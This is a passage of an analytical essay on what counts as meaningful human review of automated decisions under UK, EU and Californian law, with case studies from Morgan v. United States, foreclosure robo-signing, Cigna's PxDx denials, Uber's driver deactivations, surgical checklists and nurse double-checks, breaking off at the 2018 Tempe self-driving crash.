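The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* wrote the European guidelines' idea into UK law by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox reports that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

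Less therefore depends on the reviewer in Britain than in the EU. A British organisation that admits to automating a decision can usually go ahead, as long as it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, although stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Because organisations gain less by having a reviewer, they may have less incentive to invent one. However, Article 22D lets a minister declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such a declaration could settle the legal question for a category of decisions without anyone examining what the reviewers do.

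The UK regulator set out its own criteria in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which it updated on 31 March 2026 and opened for consultation. The reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. The reviewer should also take account of the relevant data and assess the decision at a point that ensures "actual impact on the outcome". The organisation should record how the human was involved.

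The ICO wants the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review also has to happen before the organisation applies the decision and while the reviewer can still change it. An office could prove both points with time stamps, which are evidence of presence.

Designing or building a system does not count as human involvement in its decisions. The ICO reasons that design happens long before any decision about a real person and cannot alter a specific outcome. A manager who sets the score above which the benefits office refuses claims may affect more claimants than any caseworker, but the refusals that follow are still solely automated. The guidance treats simple rules differently. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, a human made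 the decision and the machine only applied it. A fixed income limit at the benefits office looks like the shop's rule, whereas a score that predicts fraud involves evaluating the claimant. Many real systems combine fixed rules with predictive scores.

The ICO gives surprisingly little detail in its example of a satisfactory review. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, but does not say whether the manager asked why the employee was late or would ever have withheld a warning. A manager who checked only that the system had counted the late arrivals correctly would also have reviewed the data. The criteria are stricter than the example, and an organisation that copied the example could still have a reviewer who never changes a decision.

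California defines human involvement in more detail. Its rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output without human involvement. To be involved, the reviewer must

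- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The caseworker fails on the second point. A more conscientious colleague who reads every file but always ends up deferring to the program would probably pass on all three, because the definition covers what reviewers know, do and are allowed to do, but doesn't require their analysis to ever affect a result. This makes it weaker than the European guidelines' "actual influence", but easier for an auditor to check.

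A business that meets the definition is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, including the duties to give notice and to let people opt out. A business that falls short must generally explain in its notice how it uses the output. The California Privacy Protection Agency says this explanation may cover, for example, the role of a human whose involvement doesn't meet the definition. The same applies when a consumer later requests information about a decision. If the benefits office were a Californian business, it might have to tell people that an employee clicks "approve" without reading the file. The rule is unusual because it deals with a reviewer who is present but doesn't really participate by having the business disclose that role. It works only if the business is honest about its reviewer, and a business that wrongly believes its reviewer qualifies will send no notice.

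A business can also avoid offering an opt-out if it lets the consumer appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. This person must consider whatever the consumer submits in support of the appeal, which can include information the program did not have. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The European, British and Californian requirements overlap heavily, and most of them can be met with evidence that falls short of showing an effect.

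| Requirement | Where it appears | What an organisation could show | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | EU guidelines, UK draft, California | Job description, software permissions | Working conditions |
| Competence or knowledge of the system | EU guidelines, UK draft, California | Training records, test results | Working conditions |
| Attention to the relevant information | EU guidelines, UK draft, California | Records of files opened, notes that cite them | Presence, with some sign of attention |
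| Review of each decision before it applies | UK draft | Time stamps and names | Presence |
| Actual influence or impact on the outcome | EU guidelines, UK draft | Verified corrections, responses to planted errors | Effect |

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The program in the benefits office could be high-risk, but if it only follows rules that people wrote, it may not count as AI under the Act. The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it.

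Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes it, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

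Article 14 also names automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, especially when it makes recommendations for people to act on. The natural evidence would be a warning in the manual and a page of training slides. Both concern the conditions overseers work under, and someone can know about a bias and still have it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers defer too much. That would be difficult anyway if, as Laux and Ruschemeier believe, only expert testimony can currently prove automation bias.

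For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally forbids the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Another article requires the system's logs to identify those two or more people. This is one of the Act's most concrete rules about human involvement. It is easy to check that the log names them, but the names don't show that any of them compared the features themselves.

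Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An appointment letter, a training certificate and an archive of logs would cover much of this without showing that an overseer had ever prevented any harm. The strongest basis for demanding evidence that oversight has an effect is the word "effectively" in Article 14. A regulator could argue that people cannot effectively oversee a system if trained overseers keep missing its errors.

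No organisation has yet had to meet these duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule under which the benefits office would have to defend its caseworker's role.

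### A gate or a capable overseer?

Baum and Laux argue that the two EU laws call for different kinds of human involvement. As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human was present in the decision chain, so a perfunctory gate can satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a human was an effective overseer, which requires a switch that someone is able and prepared to use. A well-run switch may therefore protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to demand.

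This is a fair account of the wording, which is all Baum and Laux claim to give, but it doesn't describe how the authorities apply Article 22. Under the 2018 guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if the human gate has no actual influence on it. In SCHUFA, the court considered how strongly the bank relied on the score rather than the bank's formal role. In one respect the guidelines demand more than Article 14, since they refer to influence on the result, while Article 14 mostly lists things that overseers must be *able* to do.

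The two laws still differ in how many decisions a human has to examine, so an office that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who can intervene without being involved in every decision. If the benefits office replaced its caseworker with an alert supervisor who watched the stream of refusals and stopped the suspicious ones, that supervisor might well be a capable overseer under Article 14. But most refusals would still go out without a human having considered them. Those refusals would be solely automated under Article 22, and the office would need one of the exceptions to send them.

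Baum and Laux accept that giving both jobs to the caseworker is sometimes unavoidable, but warn that someone who helps to run a process may lack the critical distance to oversee it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, who looks at patterns across many decisions, and designing the system to show where the reviewer's judgment differs from independent benchmarks. The second suggestion would also give the office some evidence of whether the reviewer shaped decisions.

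### The EDPS's definitions and checklist

In its September 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation.

Under both of the EDPS's definitions, a reviewer must improve decisions as well as influence them. A caseworker who holds back correct refusals on a hunch has actual influence on the results, the criterion in the 2018 guidelines, but fails both definitions because the decisions get worse. If the program makes no errors, Reviewer D has nothing to improve, so a strict application of the definitions would not count D's review as meaningful, even though D read carefully. The definitions work better for judging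 a system of oversight over several years than for judging one reviewer's week.

The EDPS also proposes a "presumption of automation by default". Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously and arrange effective oversight. This is sensible when the logs can't show whether reviewers deferred to the system or agreed after careful thought. It may burden an office whose reviewers are all like D, but the opposite presumption would let an office whose reviewers are all like C continue unchanged.

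In May 2026 the EDPS followed the paper with a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. An institution can satisfy several of its items even if human intervention has little effect on outcomes.

| Checklist item | What the evidence concerns | How an office could tick it with no effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A document sets out roles and responsibilities | Presence | It names a caseworker who never reads the files |
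| More than one person independently oversees high-stakes decisions | Presence | Two people click instead of one |
| Training covers automation bias | Working conditions | Staff take the course and still approve everything |
| Each operator has a maximum workload per shift | Working conditions | Staff have time to open the files but don't |
| Override buttons are easy to reach | Working conditions | Nobody presses them |
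| Operators periodically decide without the system | Ability to judge alone | They judge well alone but defer once they see a recommendation |
| The office records and analyses every override | Effect, if there are overrides | There are none to record |
| The office measures how oversight affects decision quality | Effect | It measures the effect and finds none |

The working conditions are still worth checking. A caseworker with four hundred refusals to approve in a morning can't review them properly, so a workload limit removes one cause of rubber-stamping. The checklist also includes the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, which may rarely be needed but could matter a great deal when it is.

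The EDPS describes the checklist as a tool for reflection, finding gaps and improvement, not as a formal compliance test. It also warns that a system that often needs human intervention to work correctly has design deficiencies and shouldn't be used until the organisation has dealt with the risks. If an organisation follows this advice, its reviewers will have fewer errors to catch, so their everyday work will provide less evidence that they would catch them.

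The checklist addresses this shortage by recommending regular "anomaly injections", in which the office plants errors and documents how accurately and quickly its operators respond, provided that the exercise doesn't harm anyone or impair the operators' work. This comes closest to testing participation, but the checklist sets no pass mark, so an office whose operators missed every planted error could still meet the recommendation by documenting the misses.

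## How has sign-off without judgment arisen in administration and business?

Long before computers prepared decisions, officials signed decisions that other people had prepared. In the 1930s, a dispute over the cost of selling cattle required American courts to decide what such a signature proves.

### The Secretary of Agriculture's signature

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, signed an order that cut the maximum rates market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock on commission at the Kansas City Stockyards. The law required a "full hearing" first, and formally there had been one. An examiner had taken evidence, an acting secretary had listened to the oral argument, and the order described the procedure. The agencies challenged the order in fifty suits, alleging that Wallace had not heard or read the evidence or the arguments himself and had relied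 on what his staff told him.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". He meant that the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence, though assistants could take and analyse it. If only an assistant had considered and appraised it, the order was invalid even if the right official had signed it. The Court also held that the order's own account of the procedure was not conclusive, so the market agencies challenging the order could try to prove that the hearing had been inadequate.

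The proof had to come largely from Wallace. After the case went back to the trial court, he answered written questions, and he and several of his assistants testified. Wallace said he had dipped into the bulky record from time to time to get its drift. He had taken the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. He described the order as his own independent reaction to his staff's findings. Wallace resembles the caseworker who reads the program's summary of a claim but not the file.

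In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order because the officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted the findings, and the agencies had no chance to see and answer them before Wallace signed. The Court never decided whether Wallace had read enough.

By then, a court was holding more than half a million dollars in disputed fees. Wallace reopened the proceedings to decide who should get the money, admitted new evidence, and in 1939 set rates for 1933 to 1937 at the same level as before. The government then asked the trial court to distribute the money at these rates. The agencies opposed this and, with the court's permission, questioned Wallace at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. They also emphasised a memorandum that Wallace had disregarded, in which one of his own officials had raised points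 in their favour. They used it against him, although overruling staff advice would normally make a reviewer seem more independent.

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order, and Justice Frankfurter wrote that Wallace should never have had to answer questions about how he reached his decision. Nobody may question a judge this way, because it "would be destructive of judicial responsibility", and Frankfurter thought officials who decide cases in a similar way deserve the same respect.

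Justice Roberts dissented. The new order kept the old rates exactly and, with one immaterial exception, every cost finding to the fourth decimal place, although the agencies had shown that their costs had risen. Roberts thought Wallace had plainly not considered the changes. The majority noted that Wallace had mentioned the changes in his findings, such as the growing number of animals that arrived by truck, and concluded that he had weighed them and still thought the old rates proper. An unchanged result is consistent with both interpretations, just as a thousand approvals are consistent with both Reviewer C and Reviewer D.

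The 1936 ruling concerns the official's duty and the 1941 ruling concerns how anyone may prove a breach of it, so the two are consistent, but together they make the duty hard to enforce. An order is invalid if the official did not consider the evidence, but a challenger usually has to show this from documents that the official's own department wrote. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed exceptions, including where there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. To use that exception, a challenger needs good evidence of a sham before being allowed to question the person who could confirm it.

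There are decent reasons for the limit. Without it, everyone who lost a case before an agency could make the agency's head testify. The testimony may also be of little use. Wallace told the court, probably sincerely, that the conclusion was his own, but his answers could not establish whether he would have noticed if his staff had got the rates wrong.

### Ten thousand documents a month

In much of the United States, a lender needs a court's approval to foreclose on a home. Many of these cases never reach trial, and the court relies instead on an affidavit, a sworn written statement from someone who claims personal knowledge of the loan and the amount owed. A notary certifies that the signer appeared in person and took an oath. This checks the signer's presence much more formally than a click on "approve" does, and lying in an affidavit is a crime.

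Jeffrey Stephan led a team at GMAC Mortgage, which collected payments on home loans and handled foreclosures. He signed up to 10,000 documents a month. Even if he had done nothing else for eight hours a day, he would have had about a minute for each.

In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer for a Maine homeowner named Nicolle Bradbury, questioned Stephan under oath. Stephan said that he looked at the borrower's name and the figures but did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached. He also did not sign in front of the notary. Although he had sworn to know much more than he checked, he did a little more than the caseworker in the benefits office, because he might have stopped an affidavit with an obviously wrong figure.

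The press called Stephan and other human signers like him "robo-signers". GMAC Mortgage halted evictions and foreclosure sales in 23 states that September, and the Maine judge withdrew an earlier ruling against Bradbury. Several large banks also suspended foreclosures after similar testimony about their own employees. The attorneys general of all fifty states began a joint investigation in October 2010. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over the affidavits and other abuses.

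It is less clear how many foreclosures would have turned out differently if the signers had read the files. In late 2010, federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers. They found serious faults in how the servicers prepared affidavits, but also that the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments. The review did not fully reconstruct each borrower's payment history, so it could have missed people who had fallen behind only because a servicer misrecorded their payments. Even where the foreclosure was justified, the court had relied on a witness who did not know the facts.

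### Cigna's medical directors

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, the formal record of this review was a medical director's signature on the denial.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it accepted each test or procedure. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and medical directors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said fifty claims took ten seconds.

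Internal company documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that rate, the doctors would have spent about 100 hours on all of them, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

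Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the PxDx system, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. An ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay claims for inexpensive tests. PxDx made it profitable to reject them. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated that it would reject over 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, and that decision did far more to determine who got paid than any medical director's signature.

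One rejected claim was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician, and the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna had estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals were unlikely to reveal how many denials were wrong.

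Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody lost access to care. A congressional committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, and patients sued.

Cigna set out its defence more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a proposed class action in California. Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they agreed to a denial. It says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' claims even if it were true, because the directors could rely on coverage policies that already reflected the medical evidence.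 In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The argument about reliance on policies has some merit, because if a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, someone can quickly compare two codes and get the right answer under the policy. But a computer can do that too, and a doctor who only confirms the comparison contributes no medical judgment. The plaintiffs argue that California law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Van Terheyden's case suggests why this could matter, since the outside reviewer relied on a medical record that the original process had not used.

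The court dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits in March 2025. According to Cigna's account of the ruling, the plaintiffs could not identify anything in their health plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. The court allowed some of them to continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law.

The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that two named plaintiffs remained on 24 August 2026. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses. Both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their request to represent a wider class, with written arguments on it finishing in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. When the stipulation was filed,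 the court had not ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

### Uber's risk team

Uber also claimed that its staff had reviewed what its software flagged, but it had to substantiate this in court in the Netherlands. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that the closures were solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits.

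Uber described a two-stage process in which its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and employees on a risk team in Kraków then investigated by hand. A deactivation required a unanimous decision by two employees, according to a case summary from the WageIndicator Foundation. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, adds that internal protocols required these employees to analyse facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed a fraud. As described, this was a better review than many offices have. The court of first instance accepted the process in 2021.

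The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that part of the ruling in April 2023. For three of the drivers, it found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation that Fountain Court Chambers quotes. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures showing that the risk team had spoken to drivers after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

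The protocol described what the employees were supposed to do, and the two-employee rule ensured that two people were present, but neither showed what those people had done about these drivers. Uber might have had a stronger case if it had reported how often the risk team cleared drivers the software had flagged, although even that would not have shown that the team cleared the right ones.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court considered enough to make human intervention plausible. An interview is better evidence than a protocol because the interviewer can learn information that the software doesn't have. But an interviewer may have decided beforehand, and BDK Advokati mention no finding that the conversation could have kept his account open.

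The ruling on human review also determined what Uber had to tell the drivers. The court held that people have a right to information about the logic of a decision only if the decision was solely automated. The three drivers won access to that information because Uber's reviews had been inadequate. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on the ruling, Metikoš (2023) criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. The narrow reading gives companies another reason to claim that a human was involved, since a successful claim spares them from explaining the software.

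Uber continued to rely on its reviewers after it lost. It responded to the order with more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the software's profiling, according to the drivers' union ADCU in its statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay the €584,000 over its treatment of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

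### Rejected candidates

The British regulator, the ICO, found a similar problem in recruitment. Its report *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence from more than thirty employers that spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Their tools scored candidates on written applications or skills tests. Most of the employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who went on to the next stage.

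The ICO concluded that many of these decisions were probably solely automated. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and some managers did not intervene in those rejections at all. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

A manager with ten interview slots and five hundred applications ranked by score has good reason to start at the top of the list. If the first forty candidates include ten good ones, the manager can fill every slot after a careful review and never open the other 460 files. This can happen without anyone being lazy or breaking a rule, and every invitation reflects a human's judgment, but the score determines which candidates the manager considers.

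The ICO had noted in earlier work that many suppliers did not design or market their tools to make decisions, although employers could use them that way. Some employers don't claim to have a reviewer. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals that the ICO cites, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

The ICO presented its findings as a "call to action" and said they did not come from an audit or an investigation. It told employers whose managers rely only on the scores to either have someone properly review every candidate, or acknowledge that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. The thirty employers are not a representative sample, and the ICO does not say how many of them had inadequate reviews. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more confident in their practices than most, so the problem could be worse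 elsewhere.

### Would a routine audit have found it?

A routine audit might sample decisions and confirm that an authorised person approved each one. Most of the processes in these five cases could have passed such an audit.

| Case | What the formal record contained | What exposed the gap | Would a routine audit have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockyard rates | The Secretary's signature and an account of the hearing | The Secretary's testimony, though the Court never ruled on whether he had read enough | No |
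| Foreclosures | A signature, an oath and a notary's certificate | The signer's sworn testimony | No, unless it counted documents per signer |
| Cigna | A medical director's signature | Internal data on time and volume, and former employees | No, unless it used the monthly scorecards |
| Uber | A protocol and the agreement of two employees | Uber's inability to substantiate the review in court | Probably not |
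| Recruitment | A manager's selection from a dashboard | The regulator's discussions with employers | Only if it examined low-scoring candidates separately |

There is direct evidence that ordinary checks failed in the foreclosure cases. In late 2010, John Walsh, acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that neither the servicers' internal audits nor his agency's complaint data had pointed to a systemic problem with foreclosure documents. Counting the documents each employee signed would have revealed one quickly.

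Cigna also had timing data, but used it to track how fast its doctors worked. Such data can't show that a reviewer exercised judgment, but an average of 1.2 seconds per case, if accurate, is too short to read a patient's file. An auditor could have concluded this without medical knowledge. In recruitment, an employer could compare how often managers open the files of high-scoring and low-scoring candidates, if its software records this.

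Data on volume and speed would have been less useful against Wallace or Uber's risk team, because neither obviously had too little time. Someone had to ask what they had done in a particular case, and it was opponents in a lawsuit who asked, with a strong motive to keep asking and a court that could demand answers. An internal auditor rarely has either, and since 1941 courts would usually not have let the agencies' lawyers question Wallace at all.

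## How has it arisen in hospitals, vehicles and weapons?

Cigna's doctors and the foreclosure signers had too little time to judge each case. People with plenty of time can also be present for a decision without shaping it, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation itself makes this likely.

### The job that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible, and the operator is left to do whatever the designer couldn't automate. The operator usually watches the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

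Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and will be taking over when something is already wrong. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who has to step in within seconds can't do.

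Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Plants traditionally made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A complete log is therefore evidence only that the operator was present.

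The problem is deeper when the computer is there because it decides better than a person. The operator can't follow its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to overrule the computer. Bainbridge calls the operator's job "an impossible task". This argument is strongest where checking a decision is as hard as making it, and weaker for simpler checks. For example, a nurse can compare the name on a vial with the name on a chart without knowing any pharmacology.

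Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. She advises against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting fictitious threats into the X-ray images while the scanner keeps working normally. Her paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment, but later accidents and field studies have supported much of it.

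### Surgical checklists

People can also complete a check without paying attention to it when no computer is involved. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies, which the surgical team is supposed to confirm aloud at set points. A 2009 study in eight hospitals around the world reported that after they introduced the checklist, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals adopted it. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist.

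*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, drawn from three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced the checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share who died in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The complication rate fell only from 3.86% to 3.82%.

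The hospitals reported completing the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. A hospital coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed it for each operation.

One explanation is that teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted the reported compliance in an editorial accompanying the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). Urbach and colleagues also consider poor adherence a possible cause and note that Ontario required no formal team training.

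But the 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after, without a control group, and their staff knew that researchers were watching. The Ontario results do not rule out a benefit, since the confidence interval runs from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in the three months after hospitals introduced the checklist.

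The compliance figures can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to watch the operations. Levy and colleagues did this at a children's hospital for a study published in 2012. They observed 142 operations for which the hospital had recorded 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist. On average, the teams carried out 4 of the 13 items in that part, and no team carried out all of them. The study covered only one hospital, and nobody made the same observations across Ontario, but it shows that a hospital can record perfect compliance even when its teams skip most of the items.

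At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell only for patients whose teams completed it. But teams may skip items because a patient is dying and there is no time, so the lower odds may not be an effect of completing the checklist. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the apparent harm from incomplete checklists.

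Later research is mixed, but the checklist may have a real benefit. In a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% with the checklist, although the overall fall in deaths was not significant. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links a checklist to 62% fewer deaths, but the study was not randomised. The title of a review of 25 studies states its conclusion: *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*. The evidence is consistent with the checklist working when team members use it to talk to each other, and a completed form doesn't guarantee that they did.

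### Two nurses and one answer

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first gives it. The check is *independent* if each nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. It is *primed* if the first nurse says something like "this is four millilitres, isn't it?" and the second looks at the syringe and agrees. Both kinds of check can leave the same two signatures.

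The difference affects how many errors both nurses miss. Suppose each nurse alone would miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3). But if the second nurse always accepts the first nurse's answer, they will still miss 30%.

In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail how to do one. The nurses double-checked over 90% of those doses, but only 36, or 1%, independently. In nearly all the remaining checks, one nurse had primed the other.

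A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. The rates are high because any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, even if it was unlikely to harm the child. Only 231 of the mandatory checks were missing or incomplete, so the comparison is not very precise. There were also too few independent checks to analyse whether they work.

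The results were better when nurses could choose whether to ask for a check. For doses that didn't require a second nurse, they asked for one about a quarter of the time. The doses they had checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for characteristics of the nurses, patients and wards. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, and so gives the colleague something to look for. The doses may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

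The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each mandatory check. Across the hospital, this took about 133 hours of nursing time a day and cost A$2.7 million a year.

In a randomised trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in simulations with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked independently. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs found 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had missed errors at the same rate as nurses checking alone, and independently of the other, pairs would have found about 89%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because errors that are hard for one nurse to spot are often hard for another.

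Some of it was also due to nurses trying less hard when they worked in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors working alone than as the first checker in a pair, and the second check brought them no significant improvement. With a second check, experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5%. In an earlier simulation, some first nurses voiced a correct suspicion, but the second nurse talked them out of it or hurried them along.

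Field evidence is still limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only thirteen studies. Their quality varied widely, and few of them distinguished independent from primed checks. People who skip steps in the procedure may still catch errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check but found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, so an auditor who scored only the procedure would have underestimated how well they handled the hazards.

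### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The timings below come from its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

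| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
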